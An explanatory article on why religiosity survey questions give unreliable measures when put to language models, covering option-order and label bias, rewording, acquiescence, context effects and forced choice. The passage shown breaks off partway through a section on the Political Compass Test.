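# Validity limits of survey-style probes of language model religiosity

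## What a religiosity survey asks and how a language model answers it

A religiosity survey is a set of closed questions about religious belief, practice or authority. Sociologists and pollsters wrote these questions for people and use them to compare countries, generations and denominations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers now give them the same questions and treat the answers as a measure of how religious or secular a model is, or of which population it resembles. Whether the answers support that interpretation is a question about measurement, and researchers can study it without deciding whether models have beliefs or whether any religion is true.

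The question "How important is God in your life?" comes up repeatedly in this research. It comes from the World Values Survey, an international study of what people value. The interviewer shows a card with the numbers 1 to 10, where 1 means "not at all important" and 10 means "very important", and records the number the respondent chooses. Answers cover the whole scale, though very unevenly. IHSN's *Importance of God in your life (V190)*, a catalogue entry for an earlier round of the survey, lists 68,886 valid answers in the raw data, of which 42.4% are a 10 and 9.8% are a 1.

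*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists the answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave to fifteen questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o answered 7 to the question about God and rated religion as "not very important" in its life, the second-lowest of four options. A person could give both answers without contradiction, since plenty of people care about God but little for organised religion, and an interviewer could ask her what she meant. It is much less clear what GPT-4o's 7 refers to.

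Other researchers change the question before using it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only this item, has models answer as people from various demographic groups, and compares the spread of their answers with human data from 64 countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) replaces the ten-point scale with four verbal options, from "not important" to "very important". *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) requires the model to state a probability for each of the ten points. Two papers that report a result on "the importance of God" may therefore have measured rather different things.

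### Belief, practice and authority

Belief items concern what a respondent thinks is true. A widely used American example is the General Social Survey's *god* question, in which respondents look at a card and pick the statement closest to their own belief. The table gives shortened versions of the six statements and the unweighted answers from 2022.

| Code | Statement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
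| 1 | Does not believe in God | 158 | 6.8% |
| 2 | Does not know whether there is a God, and sees no way to find out | 176 | 7.5% |
| 3 | No personal God, but "a Higher Power of some kind" | 336 | 14.4% |
| 4 | Believes "some of the time, but not at others" | 125 | 5.4% |
| 5 | Believes, but has doubts | 382 | 16.4% |
| 6 | "I know God really exists and I have no doubts about it" | 1,159 | 49.6% |

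Practice items are about what people do. The General Social Survey's *pray* item has six options, from "several times a day" down to "never". In 2024, 1,080 of the 3,269 people who named a frequency chose the top option and 655 chose "never". The same survey's *prayfreq* item also measures how often people pray, but it has eleven options numbered in the opposite direction, so 1 means "never" in *prayfreq* and "several times a day" in *pray*. The World Values Survey item has eight options, two of which ("only when attending religious services" and "only on special holy days") name occasions rather than rates. A person who answers any of these items is reporting her own habits, accurately or not. A language model has no ordinary week in which it prays or fails to pray, so the option it picks is not a count of prayers.

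Authority items concern the standing of religion against other sources of judgment. In the World Values Survey, people agree or disagree that "whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right". Another item reads "Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws", and respondents rate from 1 to 10 how essential this is as a characteristic of democracy, not whether it would be a good arrangement. A low score is therefore weak evidence of secular views. A devout person who wants clerics to interpret the law may well answer 1 because she does not think of that arrangement as democratic, and a model can arrive at 1 from a textbook definition of democracy. In a separate item, respondents judge a system under religious law without parties or elections, from "very good" to "very bad", which is closer to what researchers usually want to know.

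### Ordered scales and what an average means

Strictly, a Likert item is a statement that respondents answer on an ordered scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, though people often use the term for all such questions. One example is the General Social Survey's *godmeans*, "To me, life is meaningful only because God exists", which has five points and a neutral middle. The item on science and religion is another, with four points and no middle. Questions that have respondents rate the importance of God, report how often they pray, or choose among six statements about God are not Likert items.

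Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit called acquiescence. This can raise a religiosity score built from Likert items if agreement counts as the religious answer, but it has no obvious effect on answers to a question about how often one prays.

Averaging the answers creates another problem. If a researcher codes the six statements about God from 1 to 6, ten people who all choose "higher power" have a mean of 3. So do six firm atheists and four people who know that God exists, though none of them chose "higher power". The list also mixes what kind of God a person believes in with how sure she is. The coding treats "higher power" as a quantity of belief, one step above agnosticism and one step below believing on and off, but someone can be entirely certain of an impersonal higher power.

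Cranney's *The Existential Effects of Belief* treats people who are confident that God exists as a separate group. Using General Social Survey data, it compares them with nonbelievers, believers in a higher power and believers who sometimes doubt, and finds that the confident group has a stronger sense of purpose in life. The cross-national *beliefs about god report* also groups respondents instead of taking a simple mean. It counts people as strong believers only if they are certain that God exists, have always believed, and strongly agree that God concerns himself with each human being personally.

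Work on language models does use the mean. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and reported an average belief in God of 4.58 on the six-point scale. The Americans' 2022 answers in the table above average 4.66 when scored the same way. Half of the Americans chose 6, while none of the three models averaged above 5.00, so the two sets of answers are quite different despite their similar means.

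It is also unclear which question the models received. The paper's methods section names the six-option item, but the supplement prints a four-option item with the wording of the General Social Survey's *godchnge*, whose options combine present and past belief ("I believe in God now, but I didn't used to"). The supplement also describes recoding the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, and one of its tables gives the starting average as 4.50, not 4.58. These discrepancies don't necessarily undermine the paper's main comparisons, which concern changes within the same models, but they make the level of belief hard to interpret.

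### From prompt to recorded answer

A researcher first has to turn an interview into a text prompt, and something is always lost in doing so. World Values Survey interviewers must read the questions verbatim and in a fixed order, and the question about God comes after 163 others, the last six of them on science and technology. A model often gets the question alone. Interviewers also have a code for "don't know" that they may not read aloud, though respondents can volunteer it. The 2018 religion questionnaire of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) instead prints "Can't choose" among the answers to its opening questions. Someone writing a prompt has to decide whether to include such an option, because a model given only ten numbers is in a different position from a person who can say they don't know.

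The prompt usually labels the options with numbers or letters and ends with an instruction about format. Kim and colleagues publish their prompts. For belief in God, the model had to reason step by step and then give only the number of its chosen option. For life after death, the options were yes and no, and the model had to return a single number. The prompt also said the model could decline by choosing the neutral option, but the list had no neutral option.

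The model then processes the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the computer almost always draws the most likely token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. GPT-4o gave its 7 at temperature 1, so a second run could have produced a 6 or an 8.

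After a language model learns to predict general text, developers use examples and feedback to train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This stage, called post-training, also shifts the probabilities of the model's survey answers, so a score applies to one version of the model and depends on more than the text the model first learned from.

One of the two main ways to record the answer is to let the model write a reply and extract the chosen option from it. Because sampling is random, careful studies repeat this many times. Kim and colleagues, for example, list 100 runs for the question on God. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* also relies on written replies, but it has the model write ten probabilities as text. These may not match the model's actual probabilities of choosing each answer.

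The other method is the next-token reading. Here the model writes nothing. The researcher stops at the point where the answer would begin, looks up the scores of the option labels alone, and rescales them so that their probabilities add up to one. If *z* is the score for a label, the probability of option *k* is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the listed options only. For a numbered scale, one can then compute an expected value, Σ k · p(k), which serves as the model's position. Kim and colleagues use this calculation to tune one of their interventions, and they take the answers to a larger set of General Social Survey questions from next-token probabilities too. They call the method standard practice and note that it avoids the noise of free-form replies.

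Reading answers from token probabilities has its own problems. If a model puts 95% of its probability on the opening words of a refusal and 5% on the numbers, rescaling discards the refusal and leaves what looks like a clear answer. Expected values can also mislead. For example, a model that gives 60% to "does not believe" and 40% to "no doubts" averages 3, the code for a higher power. Some models also split numbers into single digits, so 1 and 10 begin with the same token, and the first token's probabilities can't distinguish the two ends of the God scale.

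This one paper gives only a hint of how much the choice of method matters. The three unmodified models averaged 4.58 on a scale from 1 to 6, which corresponds to about +0.43 on a scale from −1 to +1 and could be described as "fairly religious". In the experiment with next-token readings, the same models scored +0.03 on belief in God, which the paper describes as essentially neutral. The gap does not isolate the effect of the recording method, because the scoring also differed and the wording may have.

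### Reliability, validity and the step to training

Psychologists and survey researchers assess measures by their reliability, construct validity and predictive validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. For example, a model that rates the importance of God at 7 should not rate it at 2 when the scale runs from 10 down to 1. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named after. A "religiosity" score should not go up merely because a model agrees with most statements it is shown. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the survey. If a model scores as devout, that score should help predict its reply to a user who wonders whether to keep a religious fast while ill.

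Reliability does not guarantee the other two. A model that always picks the first option gives consistent answers if the option order is fixed, but those answers carry no information about religion.

Among people, religion questions have some support of this kind. Pew Research Center's *The Global God Divide* (2020) surveyed 38,426 people in 34 countries and found that, within a country, less religious respondents were generally more likely than highly religious ones to say that a person can be moral without believing in God. The median share who said that religion plays an important role in their lives was 62%, compared with 61% for God and 53% for prayer. Such patterns are part of the reason to treat a person's answer as a sign of something broader, but a researcher who wants to rely on them for a language model has to show that they hold for the model too.

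Using these surveys in AI development requires several inferences. The researcher takes a model's answer as a sign of a trait, such as being religious or secular, and expects that trait to affect the model's conduct towards users. The expected conduct then becomes a reason for developers to choose one alignment target (the values, views or rules of conduct the model should follow) over another.

Kim and colleagues disabled the internal mechanism by which their models refuse harmful requests, and the average score for belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81. From this and similar shifts, they conclude that safety training suppresses spiritual belief. They suggest that this may limit a model's capacity to take part in religious discussion, and they urge developers to consider such side effects. Their experiments consist of surveys, tests of reasoning and social understanding, and measurements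 of the models' internal states. None includes a conversation with a religious user. Their advice therefore rests partly on a conjecture that survey answers indicate how a model will behave in such conversations.

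## Whether answers repeat when options are reordered or questions reworded

A researcher can test the reliability of a religiosity survey by asking the same thing in two slightly different forms. Reversing the options, or labelling them with numbers instead of letters, doesn't change what a question means, so any change in the answer is measurement error. Rewording is harder to interpret because it may change the question's meaning. A woman who believes in an impersonal force may say no to "God" and yes to "a higher power" without contradicting herself. Some change in answers after rewording is therefore correct, and a model that gave the same answer whichever noun the question used would also be a poor source of information.

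The main experiments use surveys of general values, politics, work or household circumstances. Some include religious questions from the World Values Survey, but their published results are pooled. The experiments show how unstable survey answers are in general, but give no separate figure for the question about God.

### Preferences for a letter or a place in the list

Moving "very important" from option A to option D changes both its label and its position. A model might choose an answer because it is labelled A, because it is listed first, or because of what it says, and researchers can't determine which from a single prompt.

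Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models and took next-token readings. They showed the options in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders for long lists and 50 for OpenAI's models, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. Over all these orders, every answer appears equally often beside every letter, so a model that responds only to content should choose each letter equally often. The researchers therefore measured the preference for A as

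A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the average probability of choosing A and *k* is the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always chose A would score 0.5.

All 43 models substantially favored the answer labeled A. The bias was strongest in small models, those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so the models favored the letter itself. Post-training did not noticeably weaken the bias.

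Averaging over all the option orders removed the advantage of any one letter. After averaging, the base models, which had received no post-training, gave almost equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Their answers hardly differed between the question about sex, on which Americans split about evenly between male and female, and the question about whether they gave birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no". Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the human data, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

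An even spread of answers may be a sensible reply to a census form, since a model has no sex or health insurance. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in opinion surveys with thousands of questions, including the World Values Survey, where models looked most similar to whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers.

Santurkar and colleagues compared base models' answers with American opinion polls and found the models closest to Protestants and Roman Catholics, among other groups. In those polls, Protestants and Catholics are also the religious groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. The models' apparent Christian leaning may therefore arise because their answers barely depend on the questions.

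Later experiments found that models tended to choose options at the end of the list. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine post-trained models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered the original and eleven altered versions of every question 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The models had to reply in writing with only the label of an option. When the researchers reversed the options, each kept its number, so "1 = very important" moved to the bottom of the list.

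All nine models chose the same option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this may come from the "don't know" option, which was last in the original list and first in the reversed one. Qwen-2.5-7B declined or gave an unusable answer in 40% of the original interviews but only 8% of the reversed ones, so answers shifted from "don't know" to other options. That is still an effect of position, but it makes the shift between the substantive answers harder to measure.

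The table gives the share of the 62 questions for which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change.

| Model | Options reversed | Question paraphrased | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 55% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 66% | 44% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47% | 29% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 44% | 40% |
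| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 2% | 0% |

An exact match is a strict criterion. A model that chose between two options with equal probability would produce the same counts in two batches of 25 runs with an identical prompt only about one time in nine. The smallest Llama models answered erratically even when the prompt stayed the same, so their near-zero figures reflect both randomness and the effect of the reversal.

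Order effects are easier to separate from random variation in Mistral, Phi and Yi, which each gave the same answer to ten-point questions in all 25 runs of a prompt. Yet across the whole set, reversing the options changed the results for 32% of the questions with Mistral, 47% with Phi and 53% with Yi. Running one prompt many times, as careful studies do, can't reveal this kind of error. For most models, results also matched less often between the two orders as the scale grew longer, which is a concern for the ten-point question about God.

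Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found a bias towards option A, labelled the options with letters, read next-token probabilities and tested many base models. Rupprecht and colleagues, who found a bias towards the end of the list, used numbers, written replies and only post-trained models. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard order correction to published religiosity scores, because even the direction of the error depends on the set-up.

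### Whether another way of recording answers helps

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of recording an answer on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, some of them about religious values. Two were the next-token reading and the written reply, which they sampled ten times. The third uses the probability of a whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree", instead of its letter alone. For an option of *n* tokens, one first computes its perplexity,

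PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token after all the preceding ones. A low perplexity means that the option is a likely continuation. Dividing 1/PPL for each option by the sum of these values over all options gives probabilities that add up to one.

The researchers reversed which label went with which answer, replaced the letter labels with numbers, and varied the style of the prompt, all without changing the question. In one style, they started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option". They then counted how often the most likely answer changed.

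All three methods were unstable. The whole-option method changed least on average, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones under every method. Some earlier work had recommended written replies as more robust, but they had no consistent advantage over next-token readings when the prompt style changed. They did do better under reordering and relabelling in the Llama and Qwen models. Averaging over prompt styles did not remove the effects of order and label. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to order and label, with a correlation of 0.93 for written replies.

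One of the largest effects came from tokenisation. Many models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space before it. In some cases, looking up one token instead of the other changed the top answer on more than half of the questions, even with the same prompt and model. A reader of the finished paper would have no way to notice this.

### Why a letter or a position changes the answer

A model computes the score of each option label from the whole prompt, so features that have nothing to do with the question can raise or lower it. One can think of the score of option *k* as a sum,

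z_k = c_k + l_k + s_k,

in which *c* stands for the content of the option, *l* for its label and *s* for its position. This is a simplification, but it shows how a modest preference can matter. An extra point for a label multiplies its odds by *e*, about 2.7. If the content leaves two options at 50% each, the extra point turns this into 73% and 27%. If the content favours one option by 99 to 1, the same point for the weaker option only raises it from 1% to about 2.7%.

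Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models favour the letter A because they have not acquired the skill of answering lettered questions, which appears only in larger models, and so do not connect the letter with the answer beside it. Other models prefer the last option. People who hear a list of options also tend to favour the later ones, while people who read a list tend to favour the earlier ones. Survey researchers attribute these habits to respondents settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. The similarity between models and people is only in the outcome, however, and the experiments do not identify what inside a model produces the preference.

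### What averaging over two orders can correct

The usual remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the answers. In an invented example, a model answers the six-point question about God, coded from 1 for "does not believe" to 6 for "no doubts". It chooses 4 for its content in 70% of runs and picks whichever option comes last in the other 30%. Its mean answer is 4.6 when the options run from 1 to 6 and 3.1 when they are reversed, which averages to 3.85.

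In ascending order, the last option is 6, and the mean is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6.

In reversed order, the last option is 1, and the mean is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.

A score of 4.6 is close to the American average of 4.66, while 3.1 is close to the code for an impersonal higher power. A researcher who tried only one order could describe this model as typically American or as vaguely spiritual, depending on which order they chose.

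The average of the two means is 3.85. It no longer favours either end of the scale, so the direction of the bias has gone, but it still falls short of 4. The position-driven answers now average 3.5, the midpoint, and pull the score towards it:

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.85.

The shift is small here because 4 is already near the middle of the scale. A model whose content-based answer was always 6 would average 5.25, and one whose answer was always 1 would average 1.75, so the real difference of five points would shrink to 3.5.

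Position bias can reverse a ranking of models by religiosity. Suppose one model chooses by option position in half of its runs and answers 6 in the rest, while another chooses by position in only 10% of runs and answers 5 in the rest. If the position-driven answers average 3.5, the first model scores 4.75 and the second 4.85. The second model appears more religious only because position affects its answers less often.

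If position works exactly as in the example, the researcher can recover the content-based answer. On a scale with *K* points, the gap between the two orders equals the share of position-driven answers multiplied by K − 1. Here the gap is 1.5, so the share is 1.5 / 5 = 30%. Removing that share from the average gives (3.85 − 0.3 × 3.5) / 0.7 = 4. But real models may favour a label as well as a position, or favour the last option more strongly on some questions than on others, and then the calculation gives an answer that looks precise but is wrong. The gap is still worth publishing because it measures how far position alone can move the score.

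The layout of the options distorts the distribution of answers more than the mean. In the combined data from both orders, 15% of the answers are firm disbelief and 15% are certainty, although the model never gives either answer on the basis of content. Anyone comparing this distribution with that of a human population would see two committed minorities that exist only because of the layout.

Small differences between versions of a model also call for caution, because a slight position bias could produce them. Kim and colleagues found that belief in God rose by 0.23 points after they disabled their models' refusal mechanism. If the options ran from disbelief to certainty and the intervention also made models choose the last option in an extra 16% of runs, the mean would rise by about as much with no change in how they handled the content. There is no particular reason to think this happened,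 but results for both option orders would show whether it did.

### Evidence that order matters less

Newer work is more favourable. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and several stages of one Olmo model, on 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes that social scientists had developed and validated on people. The models rated statements on Likert scales, ten times each. The researchers computed how often each model gave the authoritarian answer, then repeated the test with the options reversed.

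Across models, the rates under normal and reversed order correlated at 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.97). The closed answers moved by only 0.03 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and they concluded that option order did not significantly affect their results. When the models instead wrote open replies and three other language models judged how far each reply agreed with the statement, the correlation fell to 0.73.

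These results suggest that some questionnaire scores remain meaningful under reversal. A correlation of 0.93 is good for comparing how authoritarian several models are overall. But it is based on one average per model, and a model's answers to individual statements may change a great deal while its average stays the same.

Such cancellation is likely in questionnaires of this kind, which include some statements that an authoritarian respondent would agree with and others that she would disagree with. If "strongly agree" comes last, a preference for the last option raises the authoritarian score on the first kind of statement and lowers it on the second. Much of this error cancels out over a long, balanced questionnaire, but it remains in a study that relies on a single question about God.

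The improvement may also reflect better models. The nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested are older, and the larger ones were generally more consistent. But the two studies differ in their models, questions and statistics, so we can't tell which difference explains the smaller effect. We also can't assume that results on authoritarianism apply to religion. A direct test would give current models the same religion items in both orders and publish the change for each item.

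### Rewording the question about God

"How significant is God in your life?" means nearly the same as "How important is God in your life?" Replacing "God" with "a higher power" widens the question to include people who reject a personal God. "Allah" is the Arabic word for God, which Arabic-speaking Christians also use, but in an English sentence it usually signals that the subject is Islam.

A human respondent answers from her own convictions, whether the word "Allah" in a question is familiar or foreign to her. A model produces its answer from the prompt, and the wording partly determines what kind of text it treats as likely to follow. English text that contains "Allah" comes disproportionately from Muslim writers or concerns Muslim life, so the word may make a devout answer more likely. The new score could then reflect a different concept of God, a different implied speaker, or both. "Higher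 power" has other associations, for instance with recovery programmes for alcoholics.

To separate error from legitimate change, a researcher needs rewordings that people treat as equivalent. An early study by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, including Llama 2 and commercial OpenAI models. It used changes known to shift human answers, such as removing the middle option, as well as changes that do not, such as typing errors.

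No model followed the human pattern across all the biases, and every model's answers changed significantly under harmless alterations. Llama 2 70B came closest to human behaviour, but harmless alterations shifted its answers in the tests of three of the five biases. When the models were uncertain to begin with, their answers were also unlikely to change in response to the bias-inducing changes, which does not fit the simple sum of content, label and position. The models are now old, and their results matter mainly because they show that sensitivity to wording is not in itself a sign of humanlike judgment.

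Rupprecht and colleagues had another language model paraphrase their questions, then checked the paraphrases by hand. "For each of the following aspects, indicate how important it is in your life", followed by "Family", became "How important is family to you?", with a request to rate its significance on the same scale. Few people would regard these as different questions, but paraphrasing changed at least a third of the results for every model. Replacing five words with synonyms usually changed fewer. Combining paraphrasing with reversed answer options affected Gemini-1.5-Pro especially strongly, leaving exact matches on only 24% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that automatic paraphrasing can alter meaning slightly, so some of these changes may not be errors.

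However, the changes are often small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested eight prompt wordings on 249 questions from the World Values Survey. The answers varied on 56.3% of the questions, but at least six of the eight wordings produced the same answer on 68.1%. On 95.5%, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. The researchers averaged the answers across the eight wordings to get the model's score, which is reasonable if the answers cluster.

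The figure of 95.5% is more reassuring for questions with long scales than for those with short ones. On a ten-point question about God, answers of 6, 7 and 8 are fairly consistent. On a question with four options, an inner option and its two neighbours cover three quarters of the scale, and on a yes-or-no question the two opposite answers are neighbours. One step can also be a large difference in religious belief. For example, "believes, but has doubts" is next to "no doubts", and belief in an impersonal higher power is next to agnosticism.

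In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply the same concern to comparisons between models and national cultures. They test whether a model's closeness to a culture is a property of the model or a product of the evaluation's design, whether closeness on some issues predicts closeness on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that survey-based comparisons have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks. Studies that use the God question to place a model near Sweden or Egypt assume that this closeness is a property of the model. If rewording the instruction moves the model closer to a different country, its original placement is weak evidence about the model.

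A good measure of religiosity should give the same result when "important" is replaced with "significant". Replacing "God" with "a higher power" changes what the question means, so the result should change too, in a direction the researcher can state in advance.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Researchers can also check whether answers to Likert items depend on content by pairing "Whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right" with a statement that science is always right in such conflicts. Agreeing with both is contradictory, but a respondent can consistently disagree with both if she thinks that sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Reverse-worded statements are rarely exact negations, so researchers should expect answers to such pairs to be opposed in general but not in every case.

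Acquiescence is easy to confuse with a preference for the last option, because both produce the same answer when "strongly agree" is listed last. Using both statements with both option orders separates them, as the table shows.

| Statement | Last option | Religious content | Acquiescence | Preference for the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is always right | Strongly agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
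| Religion is always right | Strongly disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Science is always right | Strongly agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Science is always right | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

A model's answer to the prompt in the first row can't show on its own why the model agreed. Across all four prompts, a religious respondent changes its answer when the statement changes, an acquiescent one always agrees, and one that chooses by position changes its answer when the options are reordered.

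Current models still show acquiescence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 work-psychology items as those employees would. Thirteen items were reverse-worded. The study covers ordinary language models, which write their answers, and decision models, which return only a probability for each point on the scale. One product, GPT-6 Luna, exists in both forms.

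GPT-6 Luna's written answers shifted towards agreement by 0.53 standard deviations, based on the spread among human respondents. In the decision version, the shift was 1.48 standard deviations. The researchers could not verify that the two services run the same model, and the prompts also differed, so the output format may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, either shift would be a serious problem for a religion scale on which agreement always counts as the religious answer.

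Balancing the scale with reverse-worded statements stops mere agreement from raising the score, but like averaging over two option orders, it can hide inconsistent answers. Suppose a model answers 4 ("agree") on a five-point scale to both a religious statement and its opposite. Once the researcher reverse-codes the second answer, the scores are 4 and 2, which average 3. This looks like a neutral attitude to religion, and the researcher will notice that the two answers are incompatible only by looking at them separately.

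For items that do not ask for agreement, such as those on the importance of God or the frequency of prayer, the nearest equivalent is to reverse the scale.

### The effect of earlier questions

Researchers can give a model each question separately, ask the questions one after another in a single conversation, or put them all into one prompt. In the last two formats, the model produces each answer from text that includes the earlier questions and often its own earlier answers. If it has just written that it never prays, a low rating for the importance of God is a more coherent continuation than a high one.

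Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, compared the three formats using ten models and the profiles of 7,530 participants in an American election survey. The models rated how warmly each participant felt towards 16 groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the distance between the models' distribution of answers and the real one, which one can think of as the average number of points the models' answers would have to move to match the participants'.

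The very small Llama-3.2-1B gave answers 27.5 points away from the human ones when it received each question alone, and 18.2 points away when it received all of them together. For Llama-3.3-70B, the distances were 14.7 and 13.6. Gemma-3-4B's answers were instead closer to the human ones when it received the questions separately. These figures probably understate how much the format changes individual answers, since two formats can produce different answers that are equally far from the human ones.

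A longer questionnaire can also reveal to the model what the researcher is measuring. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* compares personality tests given one question per prompt with tests given ten per prompt. GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 all shifted towards socially desirable answers when more questions appeared together, and larger and more recent models shifted more. Larger models seem less affected by the order of options, but here their answers depended more on context. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because recognising a personality test from ten questions takes some ability.

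It is hard to predict which way earlier questions will shift a model's answers about religion. Ten questions on prayer and faith might suggest a pious audience, or a study of bias in which neutrality is the safe answer. A researcher could ask the question about God by itself, after the science questions that precede it in the World Values Survey, and after a set of questions on worship, then report all three scores.

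Some systems depend much less on the surrounding questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent the same profiles to a decision model called Tev1 4B, first with all the questions in one request, then with the questions split across three. After rounding, 98% of its answers stayed the same. The model produces a separate distribution for each question and doesn't add earlier answers to the text, which removes one way that context could affect the result.

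### How polls of people differ

Question wording also affects how people answer. The General Social Survey asks Americans to choose among six statements about God. In 2022, about 66% clearly believed, with or without doubts, and roughly another 20% either believed only at times or believed in a higher power but not a personal God. If a pollster asked the same people "Do you believe in God?" and allowed only "yes" or "no", the share of "yes" could plausibly lie anywhere between 66% and 86%, depending on how those last two groups answered. Adding "or a higher power" to the question would push the result towards the upper end, even though no one's beliefs had changed.

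When two wordings of a question get different answers, pollsters can estimate the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of the sample and comparing the results. They can also return to the same people. A woman who said she believed in God can explain what she meant, answer again a year later, and report whether she attends services. Her answers vary with the wording, her mood and the interviewer, but they vary around a view that pollsters can check against other evidence.

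If a model prefers the last option, that preference affects all 25 repeated runs in the same direction, whereas 25 people have different habits that may partly cancel out. Retesting a model a year later also differs from retesting a person, because it tests either the same fixed model or a successor with different training. When a model scores 4 on an item worded with "God" and 6 on the same item worded with "a higher power", it has no history of worship or private conviction to show which score is closer to the truth.

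A researcher can measure how much scores vary by collecting many wordings that people treat as equivalent and presenting each with the options in both orders. Scores that stay close together show only that the model has a stable tendency in how it answers questions of that kind. If the scores range from 3 to 5 on the six-point scale, any single score mostly reflects the prompt that produced it.

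## What forced choice does to refusals and neutral answers

A religiosity survey offers a fixed list of answers, but language models often decline to choose one, point out that they are AI systems, or describe what different people believe instead. Researchers who need a score from every model usually prevent such replies through forced choice, an instruction or scoring rule that makes the model pick a listed option without qualifying it.

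### Five replies that a closed scale can merge

A model that receives the question "How important is God in your life?" could reply in any of these ways:

- It declines to discuss its religious views.
- It says that it is an AI, does not pray and has no life in which God could matter.
- It says that it does not know.
- It takes a considered middle position, for instance that God matters somewhat.
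- It describes several views even-handedly and adopts none of them.

The table shows the closest option for each kind of reply on three items. The placements follow from the wording of the items, not from an experiment.

| Reply | Importance of God, 1 to 10 | Frequency of prayer | "Religion is always right", four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | None | None | None |
| "I am an AI and do not pray" | 1, or none | "Never" | None |
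| Does not know | None; 5 or 6 as a guess | None | None |
| Middle position | 5 or 6 | None; a moderate frequency is a habit, not a neutral view | "Disagree" |
| Even-handed account | 5 or 6 as a compromise | None | "Disagree", or none |

On the prayer item, "never" is a true answer for a language model, but a convinced atheist would also give it. A researcher who codes "never" as the least religious option will classify any model that answers accurately as secular, whatever it writes about religion elsewhere.

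On the authority item, a respondent who thinks religion is only sometimes right has to disagree, which puts her on the same side as someone who gives religion no authority at all.

The God item has no exact middle, so moderate faith, a guess and a compromise between other people's views can all produce a 5 or 6. The near-zero score for belief in God that Kim and colleagues report also does not show that any model took a middle position. Evenly spaced codes would put no option at zero, whether the item had four options or six, so the score must combine answers from the believing and unbelieving sides.

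### Making models choose

The best-known study of forced choice, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. The test has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers found twelve earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options every time.

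Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models each statement with its options and asked for an opinion, without instructing them to choose an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the fourth GPT model did so only once. The Llama 2 models gave usable answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. Even the most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of them.

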